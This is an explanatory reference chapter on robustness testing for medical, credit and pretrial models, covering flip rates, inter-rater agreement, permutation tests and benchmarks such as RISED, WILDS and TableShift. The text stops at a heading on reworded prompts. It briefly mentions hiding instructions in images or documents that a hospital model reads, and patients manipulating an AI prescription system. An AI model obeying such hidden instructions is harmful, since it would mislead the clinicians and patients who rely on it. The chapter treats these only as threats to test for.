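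The search then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's error $L$ as large as possible on a case $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that researchers choose the distance limit $\epsilon$ so that the altered case keeps the original's correct answer and doesn't need to be labelled again. It describes these exercises as mainly tools for basic research, not models of real security problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually produces a large distance. A limit on distance can therefore exclude harmless changes while allowing harmful ones.

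Loan records make this worse because their columns have different units. Without rescaling, raising monthly income by 600 counts as a change 300 times as large as adding two missed payments. If the tester rescales the columns first, the result depends on the scale they choose.

The two approaches overlap, because a misspelled drug name is both a realistic accident and a small edit. Xian and colleagues would test such misspellings before random strings of characters, because a search within a distance limit may produce test cases unlike anything a patient would type.

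### How many medical tests are realistic

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) checked how often published tests resemble clinical work. They searched for studies from January 2023 to September 2025 and kept 33 of 5,331 distinct results. Two physicians classified each study independently, with a senior specialist to settle disagreements. A test counted as plausible if a practising clinician might give the model that question or task in routine work, even with some information wrong or missing.

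Only 11 of the 33 studies (33%) had plausible tests. Another three mixed plausible and implausible ones, and the other 19 had none. Chang and colleagues sorted those 19 by what made them implausible:

- *Intentional misrepresentation* (15 studies) means that the test depends on an intent to deceive or attack the model, such as hiding instructions in an image or asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right.
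- *Attribute mutation* (1 study) means changing a basic fact about the patient without a clinical reason, such as swapping their gender.
- *Workflow violation* (3 studies) means presenting information in a form that no clinical process would produce, such as replacing medical terms with the token [MASK].

Involving experts didn't guarantee realism. Of the nineteen studies that reported some expert involvement, only eight had plausible tests. The article gives no agreement rate for the two physicians, so it is hard to know how many studies were borderline. Some of the classifications are debatable. Chang and colleagues put studies that distracted the model with small talk or irrelevant details under intentional misrepresentation, but patients often wander off the subject without meaning to deceive anyone.

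It is also doubtful that a test should be dismissed for mutating an attribute such as gender. A clinic will see two patients who differ in little besides gender, even though no patient's gender changes from one message to the next. If gender has no bearing on the right treatment, swapping it directly checks whether the model treats those two patients alike. The objection to [MASK] is stronger, since a doctor would write "not documented" instead. A tester should still find out what the hospital's software puts in an empty field, because it may well be a code that no doctor would type.

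### When someone has a reason to lie

False information, the largest category, causes the most trouble. Under Chang and colleagues' rules, it is plausible if it comes from a patient's faulty memory or a careless handover, but not if someone intends to deceive, even though the model may receive identical words in both cases. Their definition of plausibility also starts from what a clinician would ask, and clinicians seldom have a reason to fool the software, while patients sometimes do.

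Weight-loss injections are a good example. Which?, a British consumer organisation, sent an undercover customer to online pharmacies with a genuine weight that was too low to qualify on its own under the drugs' licence, a false claim of high blood pressure and a fake address for a family doctor. Four pharmacies supplied the drug without checking. Four others refused to go ahead without a real doctor's details, and two asked for proof of the condition. (One of the four suppliers said it prescribes at that weight even to people with no related condition, so the lie may have made no difference there.)

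Photographs are nearly as easy to fake. STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* describes how a reporter edited pictures to look heavier and got prescriptions from three companies within a week. One woman who had done the same said it took her five minutes. Although these investigations tested pharmacies rather than models, they provide information a threat model needs, including a motive, the effort involved and a rough idea of how often checks fail. The General Pharmaceutical Council's *Online pharmacies to strengthen safeguards to prevent unsafe supply of medicines* treats false answers as an ordinary hazard and requires prescribers of high-risk medicines to independently verify what the person tells them.

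Software has begun to make such decisions. A pilot in Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* mentions the concern that patients with substance use disorders could manipulate the system. The pilot excludes pain and ADHD drugs, which removes some of the strongest motives for manipulation, and sends uncertain cases to physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should also need access to the patient's existing health record, which it could compare with the patient's answers. To help decide whether to require this access, a test would have to include patients who lie.

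Intentional misrepresentation would include applicants inflating their income, brokers coaching them, and anyone slipping hidden instructions into a document that a hospital's model will read.

Plausible changes are still worth testing. Suppose 4% of messages to a chatbot misspell a drug name, and the misspelling changes the advice in 5% of those. The error then affects 2 messages in 1,000, and a hospital can weigh that rate against the chatbot's benefits. Suppose instead that a search finds some harmful misspelling for 60% of messages. If hardly anyone would type those misspellings by accident, the 60% figure is of very little use for estimating ordinary risk.

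However, a weakness that is rare among random inputs may become common in practice when the sender gains from the error. A person who wants a drug or a loan can keep trying until something works, and others may copy it. Xian and colleagues consider it sufficient, for efficiency, to focus on commonly anticipated problems. That is reasonable for accidents but less so for manipulation, because people who profit from a weakness will look for one that the tester did not anticipate.

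However, worst-case tests can search for large changes as well as tiny ones. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attack in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Attackers tend to use the easiest method. Researchers had worked out subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but knocking the sign over is much simpler. Similarly, a loan applicant can make up any answers that look genuine, however far they are from the truth.

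It is probably best to search for the worst case among the changes that the threat model allows. For a loan, the search would cover every combination of income, job history and expenses that would get past the lender's checks. Accidental changes need a separate test, weighted by how often they happen, and testers should not average the two results. Chang and colleagues call adversarial and plausible tests complementary, so the disagreement is smaller than their categories suggest. The label still matters, because a hospital that sees adversarial tests called "implausible" may drop them.

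When a search finds no change that makes a model fail, testers can overestimate the model's robustness. Gilmer and colleagues cite later work showing that 18 proposed defences against adversarial examples were less robust than first reported, because the original searches had missed changes that worked. Testers should therefore report how they searched and how many attempts they made.

### Checking that the correct answer stayed the same

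An invariance test is valid only if the change to the input preserves the correct answer. If an edit to a patient's message changes which treatment is right, a model that correctly changes its advice will fail the test.

For medical text, at least two experts should judge the cases independently, without seeing the model's output. It is better to show them the original and edited versions at separate times, mixed in with other cases, and ask for the right decision on each. Showing the two side by side and asking whether they mean the same thing encourages experts to say yes without much thought. The cases should also include a few exact duplicates. If experts give different answers to the same text 6% of the time, a 6% difference between the original and edited versions may have nothing to do with the edit.

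Experts reviewing loan and pretrial forms should judge whether two versions of an input mean the same thing, since they can't say whether a particular applicant will repay. An underwriter can confirm that two entries describe the same pay, and a court clerk can confirm that two codes describe the same offence. Some conversions, such as yearly to monthly salary, need only arithmetic. Directional tests also need review, because "a higher temperature means a higher risk" is true of a feverish patient but false of one with hypothermia. Each test has to state the range over which the expected direction holds.

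Raw agreement between reviewers can be misleading. Suppose two experts judge 200 edited cases. Both say the correct answer is unchanged in 170, both say it has changed in 10, and they split on 20, with each expert saying "unchanged" in half of those. They agree 90% of the time. But each said "unchanged" in 90% of cases, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

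$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The experts may need clearer instructions, or the edits may be too ambiguous to use.

The tester should drop the 10 cases in which the answer changed and keep the 20 disputed ones out of the main result. A third expert could settle the disputes, but a test of stability is fairer if it uses only cases with a clear answer. Disputed cases are often the hard ones, though, so leaving them out can lower the measured flip rate. If the model changes its decision in 17 of the 170 agreed cases, the flip rate is 10%. If it also changes its decision in 8 of the 20 disputed cases, the rate over all 190 is 13%. The report should give the number of disputed cases left out and the model's flip rate on them.

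## Measuring what a change does to decisions

A lender tests its credit model on 1,000 past applications, and the model approves 700 and refuses 300. The lender then changes every application in a way that should not affect the decision, such as stating income per year instead of per month, and runs the model again. Twenty approvals become refusals and twenty refusals become approvals. The model still approves 700 applications and may be just as accurate, but 40 applicants get a different decision.

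### Accuracy loss and flip rate

Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's score on case $i$ and $\tau$ for the decision threshold. The decision $d_i$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. For a model that scores the risk of default, 1 means refusal. Write $d_i^{\phi}$ for the decision on the same case after a perturbation $\phi$, and $y_i$ for the correct decision. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ cases, the *accuracy loss* is

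$$A(\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[d_i=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[d_i^{\phi}=y_i]\right)$$

and the flip rate is

$$F(\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i\neq d_i^{\phi}].$$

Suppose 15 of the 20 newly refused applicants would have repaid and 5 would have defaulted, with the same split among the 20 newly approved. The change makes 20 correct decisions wrong, by refusing 15 people who would have repaid and approving 5 who default. It also makes 20 wrong decisions correct, so the accuracy loss is zero even though the flip rate is 4%.

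If, out of $n$ decisions, $b$ correct ones become wrong and $c$ wrong ones become correct, the accuracy loss is $(b-c)/n$ and the flip rate is $(b+c)/n$. Accuracy loss can therefore never exceed the flip rate, and it can be zero however high the flip rate is.

A real lender can't calculate this accuracy loss because of selective labels, but it can calculate the flip rate. The flips also give a minimum number of errors. If the change preserves the correct answer and only two decisions are possible, one of the two decisions on each flipped case must be wrong, so 40 flips mean at least 40 errors across the two runs, even if nobody knows which run has more.

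### Direction, group and distance from the threshold

To count flips in the harmful direction, a tester counts only the cases that move from decision $a$ to decision $b$:

$$F_{a\to b}(\phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i=a \text{ and } d_i^{\phi}=b].$$

In the loan example, this is 2% in each direction. Dividing by the number of people who started with each decision is often more informative: 2.9% of approved applicants lose their loan, and 6.7% of refused applicants gain one. Which direction is more harmful depends on the use. If a sepsis model no longer raises an alert, a patient may die, while an extra alert takes up some of a nurse's time. In a pretrial case, a flip to detention harms the defendant and a flip to release may harm someone else, so a court should see both rates.

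The flip rate for a group $g$ with $n_g$ members uses only that group's cases:

$$F_g(\phi)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[d_i\neq d_i^{\phi}].$$

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 loan applicants are self-employed and 16 of their decisions flip, compared with 24 among the 900 employees. The rates are 16% and 2.7%, so the overall figure of 4% describes neither group well.

The flip rate depends on how far scores move and how many people start close to the threshold. Testers can group cases by their original distance from it, $|f(x_i)-\tau|$, and report a flip rate for each group. Flips far from the threshold deserve more attention. If a loan officer reviews only applicants within two percentage points of the threshold, the officer may catch an unstable decision there, but nobody will review an applicant who started ten points away.

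*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) shows why large movements in a score may change few decisions. Miller and Blume retrained models 100 times and compared the results, so decisions changed because equally accurate models disagreed, not because inputs were altered. In both cases, though, a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold. In their records of heart attack patients, 7% died within 30 days, and they set the threshold near 0.07. The neural networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but few decisions changed for them because their scores stayed well above 0.07.

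### Several changes, and too few cases

When a tester tries a whole set of perturbations $\Phi$, the worst-case flip rate counts each case once if any of them changes its decision:

$$F_{\text{worst}}(\Phi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\mathbf{1}[d_i\neq d_i^{\phi}].$$

Suppose the lender tests five changes on 1,000 applicants, and each change flips 40 decisions. The average flip rate is 4%. The worst-case rate, which counts everyone whose decision flips under at least one change, is also 4% if the same 40 people are affected every time, but 20% if each change affects a different 40. The worst-case rate is at least the highest single flip rate and at most the sum of them all. Testing another change can raise it but never lower it.

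The worst-case rate suits tests of manipulation, though only flips from refusal to approval would help a dishonest applicant. If each of the five changes turns 20 refusals into approvals, all for different people, 100 of the 300 refused applicants could get a loan by choosing the right change.

All these rates are estimates from a sample. For a flip rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, an approximate 95% interval is

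$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If decisions flip in 40 of 1,000 cases, the estimated flip rate is 4%, with an interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%. For the 100 self-employed applicants, the interval is about 9% to 23%, so a tester who wants precise figures for small groups has to collect more cases from those groups.

The formula fails when no decisions flip, because it then gives an interval of zero width. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in 100 cases is $(1-p)^{100}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a model that changes 3 decisions in every 100 could still show no flips in a test of 100 cases. With no flips in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the flip rate is about $3/n$, so a tester would need about 1,000 cases without a flip to lower it to 0.3%.

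### Models that answer differently each time

Credit and hospital risk models usually give the same score whenever they receive the same record, but language models often give different answers to the same input because the software picks each word partly at random. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) warn that someone who compares one answer from before a change with one from after it can mistake this randomness for an effect of the change.

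Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to see a doctor in 80% of its answers to a question and to stay at home in 20%. Two answers to that question will disagree $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time. A tester who asks once, adds a typing error and asks again has a 32% chance of recording a change in advice even if the error has no effect. The tester needs to repeat the unchanged question to get a baseline for comparison.

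Comparing how often each recommendation appears before and after the change is safer than subtracting the baseline from the flip rate. If the typing error lowers the share of "see a doctor" answers from 80% to 70%, disagreement with the original answers rises to 38%. If it raises the share to 90%, disagreement falls to 26%, below the baseline, even though the advice has shifted just as much. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% on a single question takes roughly 300 runs of each version, but a tester with many questions can pool them and run each one fewer times. The results should also include the baseline, since a patient who asks only once may get the less common answer.

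Free text has no fixed list of decisions to count, so Rauba and colleagues compare the meanings of answers instead. They generate equally large sets of answers to the original question and the altered one, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate how similar the answers to the original question are to each other, and how similar they are to the answers to the altered question. If the change had no effect, the two collections of similarities should look alike.

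To judge whether a difference could be chance, they use a *permutation test*. The software shuffles all the answers, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates the difference. It repeats this $B$ times and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{count}}{1+B}.$$

If 9 of 999 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Reshuffling reuses the model's existing answers, so the model doesn't have to be run again.

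The test can detect only differences that the similarity measure picks up. A general-purpose measure may rate "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" as nearly identical, so a tester should extract doses and recommendations and compare those directly. Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false alarm. If 20 independent tests of harmless changes each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A common correction, Holm–Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0025, which requires at least 399 shuffles.

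### Finding the worst subpopulation in existing data

Subbaswamy and colleagues test a model's robustness to distribution shift without collecting new data. They search the existing population for a part on which the model performs badly and which differs from the whole only in ways the tester allows.

In their sepsis example, only doctors' habit of ordering a laboratory test may change. The procedure has five steps:

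1. Choose the variables that may shift, $W$ (whether a doctor ordered the test), and those whose distribution must stay fixed, $Z$ (demographics and whether the patient has sepsis).
2. Choose the size of the subpopulation as a share of the data, written $1-\alpha$. A smaller share allows a more extreme shift.
3. Train a second model to predict the first model's average error from $W$ and $Z$. Call this prediction $\mu(W,Z)$.
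4. Among patients with the same $Z$, select the required share with the highest predicted error.
5. Calculate the error among the selected patients, then correct it using the difference between the errors that the second model predicted and those that occurred. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other parts of the data, so that it doesn't grade its own training cases.

In symbols, a selection rule $h$ gives each patient a weight between 0 and 1, and the worst-case error is

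$$R_\alpha=\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\mid Z\right]=1-\alpha.$$

The condition on the right requires the rule to select the same share of every kind of patient. Without it, the search might pick the oldest patients, and the result would measure the effect of changing populations instead of changing habits.

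In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with identical $Z$, doctors tested 20. The model is wrong about 30% of the tested patients and 10% of the 80 untested ones, or 14% overall. The worst 40% by expected error rate consists of all 20 tested patients and 20 untested ones. Half of these 40 patients were tested, compared with a fifth of the full group, and the model is wrong about 8 of them, or 20%. A hospital where doctors test half of such patients could therefore expect an error rate of about 20%, if nothing else changes.

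Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the method against data from a second hospital. Hospital A, which supplied the training data, ordered the test for 11% of emergency patients, and Hospital B ordered it for 23%. Among 10,000 held-out patients from Hospital A, the 39% on whom the model performed worst had a testing rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that group roughly matched its actual accuracy at Hospital B. By examining the worst groups, they also found that the model did worse when doctors tested widely instead of concentrating on patients likely to have sepsis. Even so, doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

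This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two hospitals in the same network with similar patients. Accuracy is also a poor target when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis. The 10,000 patients would include about 210 with sepsis, and the worst tenth would include only about 21 if it had the same disease rate.

The method needs data that already contain some of the new situation, and it assumes that everything outside $W$ and $Z$ keeps its relationship to them. If Hospital B's laboratory used a machine that gave higher readings, the calculation would miss the effect. The second model also has to predict errors well, and if it has the wrong form, more data won't necessarily fix the estimate. Small subpopulations are harder to assess because the variance of the estimate grows with $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, a factor that becomes 16 times larger when going from the worst 40% to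 the worst 10%. If the second model smooths out the high errors for rare, badly served patients, the worst case will look too mild.

Someone also has to decide what size of subpopulation is plausible. The researchers chose 39% because they knew Hospital B's testing rate. A hospital without such a figure could plot the error for a range of sizes and ask local doctors which testing rates they consider plausible. Lenders and courts, which lack outcome data for many people, could look for the subpopulation with the highest flip rate instead.

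### What RISED found on seven cohorts

RISED, the evaluation package from Bellibatlu and colleagues, applies flip rates to medical risk models. Its *perturbation sensitivity score* is the average flip rate over a set of perturbations. Its *threshold flip rate* leaves the inputs alone and measures the share of decisions that change when the threshold moves from $\tau_0$ to $\tau$:

$$\text{TFR}(\tau,\tau_0)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ge\tau_0]\neq\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ge\tau]\big].$$

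The software starts from a threshold of 0.50, tries 17 values from 0.10 to 0.90 and reports the largest result.

RISED estimates uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this 1,000 times and uses the spread of the results to calculate a 95% interval, correcting for bias and skew. The model passes if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is "inconclusive". The default limits are 5% for perturbations and 10% for threshold changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe these as starting values that users should adjust.

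An "inconclusive" verdict is useful because it keeps a model from passing a small test by luck. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that detecting a one-point difference from the 5% limit takes about 1,500 cases, which looks low for a single flip rate. With 1,500 cases, a model whose true rate is 4% would clearly pass only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 3,000 cases.

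The table gives results for six of the seven cohorts.

| Cohort and outcome | Test cases | Average flip rate under perturbation (95% interval) | Verdict | Largest threshold flip rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 2,000 | 6.4% (5.8–7.0%) | Fail | 19.9% | Fail |
| Heart disease data from 1989 | 61 | 7.8% (4.1–12.3%) | Inconclusive | 34.4% | Fail |
| Diabetes 130, hospital readmission | 19,899 | 0.04% (0.02–0.06%) | Pass | 49.1% | Fail |
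| US interview survey 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 1.1% (0.8–1.5%) | Pass | 22.5% | Fail |
| US interview survey 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 1.7% (1.4–1.9%) | Pass | 32.5% | Fail |
| US examination survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 2.7% (2.0–3.3%) | Pass | 9.8% | Inconclusive |

The seventh cohort, from a 2024 US telephone survey with 8,978 test cases, had the largest threshold flip rate of all, 64.2%.

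The contrast was most striking in Diabetes 130, a collection of records from 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Each perturbation flipped about 8 of 19,899 decisions on average (a perturbation sensitivity score of 0.0004), while moving the threshold flipped nearly half of them.

The perturbations were fairly mild. Bellibatlu and colleagues added 5% and 10% random noise to the synthetic cohort and multiplied every age by 1.05 or 1.06. They ran the same pipeline on Diabetes 130. The perturbations didn't include a missing field, a different diagnosis code or a laboratory value in the wrong unit. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the noise a baseline and advise hospitals to add the coding and unit changes that occur in their own records.

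The starting threshold probably explains even more. The model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.096. Giving every patient the same probability $p$, equal to the overall readmission rate, would produce a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. A model with an AUROC of only 0.636 can't improve on that by much, so the readmission rate must have been about 11%. Most predictions would then lie far below the 0.50 threshold, so the model would flag hardly anyone and small changes to the inputs would change almost no decisions.

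The large threshold flip rate has the same cause. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 raises the share of patients the model flags from almost none to about half. No hospital would make that change by accident, and the result is little guide to the effect of a modest adjustment. On the synthetic cohort, moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction flipped no more than 2% of decisions.

The pass on Diabetes 130 is therefore weak evidence that the model is stable, since a model that gave every patient the same prediction would have done even better. The model for the examination survey ranked patients far more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.964, yet its flip rate was almost 70 times as high. A fairer test would use the threshold at which the hospital intends to act, as Miller and Blume did for heart attacks, and add realistic recording errors. The narrow interval reflects only the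 choice of patients, not the choice of perturbations, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. It is also somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap treats each stay as independent even though some patients had more than one.

Although the cohort is synthetic, its results are more informative about flips. Noise at the 10% level flipped 10.1% of decisions, although the patients' ranking barely changed (the correlation between their old and new ranks was 0.972). Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the flips to a small group near the threshold, but only 72 of the 2,000 patients had scores within 0.05 of it. Even 5% noise flipped about 196 decisions, so at least 124 of those patients must have started further away.

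Doubling the noise also had oddly little effect, given that the lower level already flipped 9.8%. The records include nine yes-or-no fields for chronic conditions. If the noise reached those fields, it could turn a 1 into 0.98, and a model built from decision trees might treat anything below 1 as "no". A tiny amount of noise would then erase a diagnosis as effectively as a large amount. Real hospital records contain only 0 or 1 in these fields, so part of this failure may come from an unrealistic test.

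Comparing models on the same cases and perturbations avoids some of these difficulties. On the synthetic cohort, the tree-based model XGBoost had an average flip rate of 6.4%, logistic regression 2.7% and a random forest 1.9%. Their AUROCs were all between 0.955 and 0.963, so a hospital choosing among them on AUROC alone would have had no reason to avoid XGBoost, the least stable of the three.

### Common errors

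Averaging flip rates across perturbations can hide harm. The four perturbations on the synthetic cohort had flip rates of 10.1%, 9.8%, 3.4% and 2.5%. Adding three more perturbations as mild as the last would lower the average from 6.4% to 4.8%, just under RISED's limit, without improving the model. Testers should report every perturbation separately, along with the worst-case rate, which must be at least 10.1% here. RISED also checks whether AUROC differs between demographic groups, but its limit on flips applies to all patients together, so a group with a high flip rate could go unnoticed.

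Developers can also tune a model on the changes used in the test. When a model fails, Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest training it further on the kind of change that caused most of the flips, then rerunning the full set of tests. This repair is sensible, but the second test is too easy if it uses the same changes. A chatbot trained on messages with swapped letters may handle those perfectly and still fail on messages with missing letters. Some types of change, as well as some cases, should stay hidden from the developers until the final test.

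A weak search makes manipulation look harder than it is. Suppose each refused applicant can choose from 10 believable incomes, 5 job histories and 4 levels of expenses, and only one of the 200 combinations leads to approval. A tester who tries 10 combinations at random for each applicant has a 5% chance of finding the one that works, and so will conclude that about 5% of refusals can be overturned when the true figure is 100%. Here the tester can try all 200. Where that is impossible, the tester can plot the worst-case flip rate against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search stopped too early.

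Some flips cost more than others. Suppose a lender loses 300 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and 2,000 when a borrower defaults. If a change turns 40 refusals into approvals, and 20 of those borrowers repay and 20 default, accuracy stays the same but the lender is 34,000 worse off. In the earlier example, with 20 flips in each direction, the lender loses nothing because it approves the same number of reliable borrowers as before, and the same number of unreliable ones. But 15 people who would have repaid still lose their loans, and a calculation based only on the lender's costs leaves out the harm to them.

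## What general robustness benchmarks cover and leave out

A hospital or lender that wants to test a model can start with published *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test cases with a common scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. The best-known robustness benchmarks use damaged images, images altered to fool a model, data from new places, tables about new groups of people, and reworded questions for language models.

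### Damaged and attacked images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of objects, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption $c$, a tester adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

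$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The headline score is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. A model can lower its score, which counts as an improvement, just by being more accurate on clean photographs. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its error rate on clean photographs was also far lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress since AlexNet after subtracting each network's clean error.

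Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, comes closer to counting changed decisions. It shows a model more than 30 slightly different versions of a photograph, for instance sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and counts how often the answer changes from one frame to the next. (Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" for that count divided by AlexNet's, so their figures aren't flip rates in the sense used here.)

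*LAION-C* (2025) points out that a high score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that a model trained on similar distortions, since pictures scraped from the web already contain blur and compression. It offers six new distortions, which were hard for models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o. A hospital needs to know whether a benchmark's distortions occur in its own images, as motion blur does but fog and snow do not.

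RobustBench, from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), ranks image models by their accuracy under the worst attack a program can find within a size limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the main ranking lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The program runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The share it classifies correctly after all four is an upper limit on its true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

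*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on ordinary inputs when they are made resistant to these attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among the 186 on the leaderboard correctly classified 75.28% of pictures under attack and 93.6% of ordinary ones. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5% of ordinary pictures, so the hardened one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design, depending on the ranking.

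RobustBench also excludes models that answer partly at random and models whose output stays the same when an input changes slightly, because standard attacks fail against them even when they are no safer. Chatbots usually answer partly at random, and slight input changes almost never alter the output of decision-tree models, which are common in lending, so testers can't use this method on either without adapting it.

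### Data from new places

WILDS tests models on differences between real sources of data instead of artificial damage. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets for it, including photographs from different wildlife cameras and satellite images from different countries. The medical dataset contains 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether each patch contains a tumour. Models trained on patches from three hospitals were right on 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals but only 70.3% of patches from another hospital. Half the patches contain a tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing at the new hospital.

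Earlier research suggests that most of the variation comes from differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Three training methods intended to cope with changes of source did no better than ordinary training, scoring 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at the new hospital. The slides are still in use, and models trained the ordinary way still do worse outside the training hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

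Some of that drop may not come from distribution shift, because one hospital's slides may be harder to read than another's. Koh and colleagues prefer to compare two models on the same test data, one of which has trained on cases from the new source. However, their main figures for the hospital slides compare results from different hospitals.

WILDS includes only datasets on which a shift in the data caused a large drop in performance, so it can't show how often moving a model to a new setting makes it perform worse. Koh and colleagues left out a dataset of New York police stops of pedestrians, where the task was to predict who had a weapon. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't help. Koh and colleagues concluded that distribution shift wasn't the cause and suspected that these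 groups' records were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They also thought the widely used COMPAS records were too few and too simple, so WILDS has no criminal justice data.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) usefully sorts the shifts in 14 datasets into harmful and benign. A hospital needs the same distinction, since staff will soon ignore a monitoring system that raises an alarm at every change in the data.

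### Tables about health and credit

TableShift is the closest of these benchmarks to the models in this reference. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data. For each task, they split people (colleges in one task) into a familiar group for training and a shifted group for testing. They tuned 19 methods on the familiar group and measured accuracy on unseen cases from both. The table shows the results for a well-tuned decision-tree model on some of the health and finance tasks.

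| Prediction | How the two groups differ | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.58 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | −5.94 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.48 |
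| High blood pressure | Body mass index | −4.36 |

Across all 15 tasks and all methods, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data had a correlation of 0.81, so improving a model on familiar data usually goes with better results on shifted data. But because the correlation pools the tasks, part of it reflects that some outcomes are easier to predict than others in any group.

A correlation of 0.81 accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. Gardner and colleagues explained 99% when they also accounted for how much the share of positive outcomes differed between the groups. Some of that follows from arithmetic. Suppose a credit model is right about 95% of people who repay and 60% of people who default. If 10% of borrowers default, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If 40% default, its overall accuracy falls to 81%, even though its accuracy for each kind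 of borrower hasn't changed. A lender should therefore look at errors on defaulters and repayers separately before attributing a drop in accuracy to the model.

None of the 19 methods consistently beat standard decision-tree software. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the groups, but mainly by doing worse on familiar data. A buyer who compares only the gaps could choose a less accurate model for no benefit.

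TableShift shares the selection problem of WILDS, because a task qualified only if good models performed significantly differently on the shifted group. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models, already trained on many tables, on three TableShift tasks, including the credit line. All nine did worse on the shifted groups, by 0.003 to 0.060, and the link between familiar and shifted performance held for them too. That these gaps look much smaller than the 22.58 points of 2023 isn't proof of progress, because the size of a gap depends on the performance measure as well as the model.

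### Reworded prompts

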